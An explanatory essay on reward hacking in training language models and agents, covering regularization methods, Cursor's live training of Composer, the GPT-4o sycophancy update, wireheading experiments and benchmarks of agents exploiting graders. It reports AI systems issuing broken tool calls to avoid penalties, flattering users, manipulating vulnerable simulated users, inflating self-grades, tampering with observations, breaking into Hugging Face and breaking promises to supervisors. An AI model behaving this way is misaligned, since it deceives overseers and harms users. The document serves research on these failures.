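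Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty where a fixed rule checks the answer, as in mathematics, because the penalty slows learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but warns that dropping the penalty is risky when a learned model gives the reward. In one of the paper's runs, a small language model learned school mathematics from scores given by a larger model that had the correct answers. The small model still found ways to earn high scores for wrong answers, and its true score collapsed.

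During that collapse, the gradient, which measures how steeply the proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters, grew sharply. Ackermann and colleagues therefore replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient's squared size. They reasoned that errors in a reward model often form narrow peaks, while real quality changes more smoothly. In their experiments, the new penalty prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty on several tasks. However, their theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, and the penalty does not protect against a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

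Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at each answer separately. In GRPO-style training, the worst errors are those that flip the sign of an answer's advantage, because training then reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. They calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign, written Δ, and multiply the answer's update by

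1 − ε/Δ

With ε = 0.1, an answer with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80% of its update, and one with Δ = 0.1 keeps none. When Δ is below 0.1, the factor is negative, so training pushes in the opposite direction. The method had the highest win rate in most of the comparisons on summaries and general instructions. But a confidently wrong reward model produces a large Δ, so the bad update goes through almost unchanged.

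Training several reward models and distrusting answers they disagree on has the same weakness. Ono and colleagues cite earlier evidence that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every model rewards it.

### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

A KL penalty normally compares what two policies do in the same state, so it can miss small differences that add up. If an insulin controller gives slightly less insulin than the trusted controller at every step, its distribution of actions is almost the same, but after many steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

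Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare policies by their *occupancy measure*, which is how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They start from a trusted base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is usable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations that arise under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is easier to apply than that of Skalse and colleagues because it only requires checking whether the result is worse than a known starting point.

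They measure the difference in occupancy with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. It is the average, over the situations the new policy visits, of the new frequency divided by the base frequency, minus 1. A situation that the new policy visits 100 times as often therefore counts heavily, whereas KL counts only the logarithm of the ratio. With all gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

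true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25. The true gain is then at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If further training raises the proxy gain to 0.5 but χ² to 1, the lower bound falls to −0.125, so the true gain could be negative. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

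The table shows the median true reward over five runs in three of the test environments, with traffic and insulin scores in thousands. The two kinds of penalty are the same for single chat answers, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters there.

| Training method | Traffic | Insulin | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
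| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tested |

The occupancy penalty made the largest difference for insulin, where errors build up over time. For traffic, the ordinary KL penalty gave most of the benefit. In a fourth environment, a simulation of pandemic lockdown decisions, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward, because keeping the agent near a mediocre base policy limits improvement as well as harm.

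These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a real developer couldn't do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and also report a fault in the implementation. A second network has to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the base policy does, and it was trained too little. Policies therefore still entered situations that the base policy never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the network more reduced these visits considerably.

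Liu and colleagues also change the objective. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy for the worst of them. This gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the first example above, it guarantees 0.14 instead of 0.125. Their policies did better than the original method under worst-case rewards, as expected given that they were trained for them, and stayed competitive on the true reward. They know of no principled way to choose the correlation r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If a developer assumes too high a correlation, the guarantee may be false.

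### When proxy errors have heavy tails

All these penalties assume that a policy must move a long way to gain much from errors in the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this assumption can be false for the KL penalty. Whether it holds depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one.

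Suppose the proxy overrates an answer from the original model by more than t with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a million. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.08 nats. If it chooses answers with errors above a million instead, it needs them only once in 100,000 answers for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. By choosing rarer and larger errors, a policy can raise the average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence close to zero. If true reward has no heavy tail, its average hardly changes.

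This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same two policies each have a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They admit that real errors are probably not independent of quality, which fits the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

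They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for a chat model's answers looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best text they found for 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This suggests that those two models did not have the problem, but it is little evidence about other sources of reward. The proof also shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them.

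One response is to penalize rare answers more strongly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can put more weight on large probability ratios. One member is ln(1 + χ²), which is related to the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the 1/t² example, χ² is about 100 for both policies, so rarer errors no longer get a smaller penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the inflation of the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with text designed to fool the reward model, the proxy and true scores agreed better than under a KL penalty.

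The proof covers tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws such as 1/t². If the tail in the example were 1/t^1.5, χ² would fall from about 3 for errors above 1,000 to about 0.1 for errors above a million, and the loophole would reopen.

Capping the reward is a simpler fix, because no single answer can then earn an enormous score. Pass-or-fail rewards already have a cap. But a cap doesn't stop a policy from repeatedly exploiting moderate errors in the reward. For example, average speed has a natural upper limit, but the self-driving cars rewarded for it still blocked the on-ramps.

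## Training language models on live user reactions

Several companies now train language models on how people react to them in everyday use, so they are optimizing a proxy reward in a live product. One is the maker of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in programming agent called Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, each trained on reactions to the one before.

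### From a programmer's reaction to a new version

Composer reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. It learned mainly in simulated coding projects, which can copy a computer closely but have to guess how the person using it would react. Training on real reactions removes the guess. Each cycle has five stages:

1. Software in the editor records what programmers do after each response.
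2. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens of these interactions and convert the reactions into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, so that engineers can catch serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

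Cursor has not published its full reward formula. According to ZenML, a software company that summarized a discussion among Cursor's team, the team considered several signals, including whether programmers accept an edit, keep the code in the project, switch to another model, or stop using the product. The team was wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes because people who vote may differ from those who don't.

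In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, programmers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error. If the first figure is based on the share of edits that survive, an agent can also raise it by making only easy edits. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how a heavy focus on the acceptance rate could similarly favour many short, simple suggestions from the Copilot assistant. GitHub therefore began to count how many of the accepted characters programmers kept.

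It is unclear whether Cursor still trains this way. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data and on constructed tasks, but does not mention live updates. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

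### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Cursor first used live training for Tab, its code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

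0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A policy that maximizes this reward makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The 21% drop in suggestions and 28% rise in acceptance rate fit this design. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain was mainly fewer unwanted interruptions.

Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, whose basic formula is

direction of update = average of [ reward × gradient of ln π(a|s) ]

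Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and the gradient shows how to change the weights to raise that probability. The formula holds only if the actions in the average come from the current policy, but after one update, all existing records come from an older policy.

Suppose Composer asks too few questions, and a batch of data rewards asking. After one update on that batch, it may ask about as many as it should. Training on the same batch again would make it ask too many, because the data still rewards asking more. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as a reason to collect new data with each version.

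They also found that live rewards are noisy, so progress requires large batches. A reaction depends on the programmer and the task as well as the answer. GRPO would cancel some of this noise by comparing several answers to the same request, but RLinf points out that a live request normally produces one answer and one reaction.

The improvement from one update is also tiny. If 70% of edits persist, a 2.28% relative improvement raises that to 71.6%. Cursor would need about 6,500 edits from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error. If a single update brings a tenth of that improvement, Cursor would need about 100 times as many edits.

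### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Tab's reward is deliberately set to 0 when it shows nothing, because a doubtful suggestion is worse than none. Composer's training accidentally included two similar ways to avoid a penalty.

Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a terminal command, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded those examples. Composer then learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. To see why, suppose that success earns +1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of

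0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A discarded example adds nothing to the average in the policy-gradient formula, just as if its reward had been 0. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely.

| Chance of success | Genuine attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
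| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

With these rewards, breaking the call scores higher than a genuine attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The threshold can be higher, because many training methods first subtract the average reward. If that average is 0.5, genuine attempts at the 70% task average −0.1 after the subtraction, while a discarded example still counts as 0. Breaking the call then scores higher on any task with less than a 75% chance of success.

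Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples, as in the last column. A genuine attempt then never has a lower expected reward than a broken call. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem. Microsoft's Decision Service avoids the problem for clicks because its default reward of 0 is also the worst score a story can get.

In the other accident, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Some of these questions are useful, since programmers want an agent to check ambiguous requests. With a sound reward function, though, asking more questions would at some point reduce Composer's reward overall. Because of a quirk in the function that Cursor doesn't specify, this never happened, and the editing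 rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

Tests before each release could easily miss such a drift. If each version edited 1% less often than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but after a week of five-hour cycles the edit rate would have fallen by 28%. Engineers can see the decline by plotting the rate over time or comparing each version with a fixed older one.

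### Rewarding a chatbot for being liked

People who chat with a language model often can't test its answers the way programmers can usually test code, so their reactions mostly record whether they liked the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply.

Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance that a reply would get one. They combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimized for hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. Among new users, a share of replies with hearts that was 10 percentage points higher on the first day was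 associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and each received at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
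| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and answered one user's gibberish with a string of farewells. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on hearts also worked against safety, because people seldom give one to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

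A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The training that produced those 280 extra hearts also made the chatbot more bubbly and less helpful across all its replies. Han and colleagues prefer the version with a weight of 0.1, which showed no repetitive farewells, and regard the general problem as unsolved.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained its sycophantic update of April 2025 on a similar mixture of reward signals, which newly included users' votes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that other signals rate whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Votes are informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers.

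A small change in the weight given to user votes can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the votes give them 0.3 and 0.9. The flattering reply scores higher only if votes make up more than 25% of the total. OpenAI has not published its reward weights. The other changes it suspects, which involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone.

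The offline tests before release generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds that the update was one of a handful of candidates. It stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected, and three employees said the team had created a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

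In either version, the A/B test was a poor check on the reward. Training favoured answers that users approved of, and user approval in the test then decided which candidate was chosen, so extra flattery would have helped a model at both stages.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained in public, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

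The rollback restored a version from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the "last couple of" updates, which included the March one, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version partly for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to run a trial phase with volunteers and give hands-on testing more weight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighting long-term satisfaction may help less than it seems to, because people were also more likely to come back to the flattering version, at least during the test.

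### Whether real users expose a faulty reward

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any weak point between the recording of data and the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator simply scores higher, whereas programmers who need working code complain, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

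Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both of Composer's failures it didn't, and the problem didn't show up in the reward. Engineers caught the excessive questions by watching the editing rate. Monitoring can also find hacks in simulators. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring agents.

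The GPT-4o case supports part of Cursor's argument, since within three days public use exposed a fault that the offline tests had missed. However, users exposed it by complaining in public, while the votes and return rates that OpenAI was measuring favoured the faulty model. A programmer whose code fails will probably send a dissatisfied follow-up, which the log records, but someone who enjoys unearned praise has no reason to report it.

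Later events suggest that some users valued the agreeable behaviour. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some people complained that it was cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), users protested when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day.

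Harm to a small group is especially hard to see in such data. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An A/B test would average the manipulated users with the other 98%, and the manipulated users' votes would count in the model's favour. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

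Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases don't show which reward signal, if any, was responsible. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it couldn't tell how common such conversations were.

### Fewer and clearer verdicts on longer tasks

Most interactions with Composer are short, and feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the programmer only every few hours. Programmers will then react to each agent less often, but to complete results. A programmer may accept an edit that looks right and discover later that the feature doesn't work, and feedback on the finished feature would reflect that failure.

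One reliable user reaction can provide as much evidence as many unreliable ones. Suppose a reaction to a single edit is right about its quality 60% of the time, and a reaction to a finished feature is right 90% of the time. Those rates are 10 and 40 percentage points better than chance. If the mistakes are random, the amount of evidence grows roughly with the square of that margin, so one reaction to a feature provides about as much evidence as 16 reactions to single edits.

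However, a single verdict on a long attempt makes credit assignment harder. Also, if a task takes longer than the five-hour cycle, the verdict arrives after Cursor has replaced the version that did the work. Cursor must then either release new versions less often or train on data from an older policy.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor tried to correct individual mistakes within long attempts. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error hardly affects the final reward. The training system therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the same model less likely to make the wrong call and more likely to make a valid one. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. The final reward still applies to the whole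 attempt. A person or program must first find the mistake and write the hint, which is easy when the software returns a "Tool not found" error, but much harder when a programmer rejects a day's work because of a poor design decision near the start.

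## Agents that can influence how their reward is measured

When Composer issued broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, the fault was in Cursor's rule for which examples to count. The logging software worked correctly. Some agents can also change what the measuring process records. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its dirt sensor reads clear could push crumbs under a rug, which exploits a badly chosen reward. It could also cover the sensor, which is *reward tampering*.

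Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish tampering from a badly chosen reward because they need different remedies. A badly chosen reward needs a better definition of what to measure, but even a perfect definition fails if the agent can alter the reading, so preventing tampering requires a design that keeps the measurement out of the agent's control. Researchers often call this kind of tampering *wireheading*, after 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

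### Why more data does not help

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe both faults with one model. Each state s has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is all the agent receives:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The corruption function C_s maps the true reward in state s to the reward the agent observes. In most states, it leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward, so C_s maps every true reward there to 1. The model treats a sensor fault, a software bug and a deliberate hijacking alike because it represents only the difference between the true and observed rewards.

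Corrupted rewards are harder to deal with than noisy ones. If a noisy sensor is right on average, an agent can estimate the true reward by averaging many readings. But if a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports a high reward, every reading taken there is wrong in the same way, so averaging more of them doesn't help.

Suppose the sensor shows 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The readings fit two different worlds:

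| Place | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The sensor is wrong about the shower in world A and about the kitchen in world B. However long the robot collects data, it gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Spending 100 steps in the shower earns 0 in world A, where the kitchen would have earned 90. Spending them in the kitchen earns 10 in world B, where the shower would have earned 100. Either choice therefore risks earning 90 less than the better room would have. Dividing the time equally reduces this loss to 45 in both worlds, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one.

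Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward between 0 and 1 and every corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest possible regret. For any world with true reward R, there is another with true reward 1 − R and a corruption that produces identical observations. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the number of steps, so it can only do better in one by doing equally worse in the other.

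A learner needs some assumption about the corruption to do better. Assuming that true and observed rewards never differ by much fails in the shower example, where they differ by the full range of possible rewards. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that designers may have made some states safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot.

An agent can still fail when it knows its readings may be false and tries to maximize true reward. After visiting every state, it settles on the one whose reading seems to be the best evidence of high true reward, but it can't find out whether that reading is false. In some specially constructed environments, it does almost as badly as possible, even though few states give false readings, many states are good and the agent can move freely.

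### Three agents and a false maximum

Suppose a robot can stay in any of 25 places. The shower has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The sensor is correct in the other 24 places, where the reward is 0.9 in four rooms and 0.1 in the remaining 20 places.

An agent that maximizes observed reward stays in the shower and earns a true reward of 0.

A *quantilizing* agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward meets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the shower and the four rooms qualify. The agent chooses one of the five and stays there, so its expected true reward is 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72. It gives up little observed reward, since the five places average 0.92. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold limits the average loss to about 0.06 per step. That guarantee holds only if good states are common, for example if at least half of all states are worth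 0.5 or more. The 25 places don't meet this condition, but quantilizing still works in this example because the good rooms outnumber the shower.

Everitt and colleagues ran this comparison on a grid with the same rewards, 100 times for a million steps each:

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, random moves weighted by estimated value | 0.657 | 0.111 |
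| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilizing agent's true reward had a standard deviation of 0.32. This and the average are consistent with about 85 runs settling on a good tile and 15 on the false one. With only one good tile, the average true reward fell to 0.05 at this threshold, and the best threshold tested gave 0.38.

The Q-learning agents also behaved randomly, but they chose random moves instead of random destinations. If nine doors lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, an agent that picks a door at random usually ends up in the shower. A quantilizing agent chooses between the two rooms with equal probability, however many doors each has.

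The third agent can get evidence about the shower from other places, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is there, so it gets no evidence that a false maximum is wrong. If at most one place corrupts the information the third agent receives there, asking about the shower from three places gives at least two correct answers, and the agent can trust the majority. If up to q places may corrupt information, it needs to ask from more than 2q places, or from one place known to be safe. It then learns every true reward and can stay in a room worth 0.9.

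Asking in several rooms and taking the majority answer works only if the corruption depends on where the robot is when it asks. If the person wrongly believes the robot should be in the shower, they will give the same answer in every room, and the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens when an agent's own actions change the corruption over time.

### Language models that grade themselves

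Africa and Ting tested the simplest case of an agent that controls its own measurement. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. Each model trained under three conditions:

- An outside measure of accuracy supplied the reward.
- The model also graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the outside measure.
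- The model's own grade was the reward.

If a top grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most 0.2, an agent earns at least 0.8 more at a step by giving the top grade than by doing honest work. Africa and Ting prove that giving the top grade is then the best policy for any discount factor.

Llama learned this policy in training. When it graded its own summaries and received the grade as its reward, the reward rose close to 1, but accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside source. The low accuracy is unsurprising because nothing in the self-graded condition rewarded a good summary.

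In the two conditions with self-grading, the average grade for summaries exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when training ignored it. Separating the grade from the reward therefore left more than half of the inflation in place, and this remainder was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but got 75% of the answers right, so an agent can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

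### Gridworlds and tasks with tools

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested larger models on a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Some of these environments have both an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. In the tampering test, the agent should water tomatoes but can alter its own observations so that every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, which was the highest hidden reward of the four models but about a third of the maximum.

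The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal, so a gap between the two rewards doesn't prove that a model meant to cheat. A good score can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best score on a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In one environment, a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward. After training, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Prompts to explore, a longer history and finer credit assignment did not solve the problem, because the models found the shortcut early and had no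 successful safe attempts to learn from. This training did not include the tomato environment, so the result shows how optimization exploits a flawed reward but not whether it increases tampering.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks closer to real work, such as cleaning data and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and edit files. A grader outside their workspace checked the answers, and a set of rules searched the logs for six kinds of exploit. A manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed that 47 contained exploits. The benchmark's exploit rates cover more than tampering with the evaluation, since skipped steps and leaked answers made up over half of the exploits.

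The exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The closest comparison to R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement. V3's rate was 0.6%, or about two exploits, compared with almost 40 for R1-Zero. The difference is too large to be chance, but everything after the initial training differed between the two models, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

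Thaman also hardened the environments by restricting access to files, protecting the evaluation code and checking each step. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. These protections address only the exploits seen so far, and a more capable model may find others.

Models that rarely use exploits on easy tasks may use them more often on hard ones. When Thaman made honest solutions harder but left the opportunities for exploits unchanged, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, which is not statistically significant on its own, and R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Exploits also became much more common in task chains long enough to include a step whose result the model couldn't check for itself.

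All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have gone further. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Do agents pursue reward or follow habits?

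An agent that exploits its grader may be aiming at reward, or it may be repeating behaviour that earned reward in training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that repeated behaviour is the better default explanation. In a policy-gradient update, reward only changes the probability of what the agent did. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, its training hasn't made it more likely to press the button. A robot that has come to value tidy rooms would also have a reason not to press it, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would train it to stop tidying.

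Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about that.

The Q-learning agent that stayed on the false tile doesn't refute Turner's argument, which is about real-world agents that don't try everything. This agent had visited every tile and learned directly that the false one gave the most reward. The self-graded models don't refute the argument either, because they sometimes gave high grades by chance and training made those grades more common, which requires no understanding of reward.

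Language models create a difficulty for the argument because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may reason about scoring from the start. If that reasoning raises their scores, training will strengthen it. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, wrote more about how someone might grade or monitor it as reinforcement learning continued, even in a test where its reasoning did not get longer overall. Successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare over the same period, so thinking about the grader did not always lead to cheating. Researchers also can't tell from the written reasoning whether a belief about the grader changed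 what the model did.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They made the grader and leadership disagree because a model that read only about the grader might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing.

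Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

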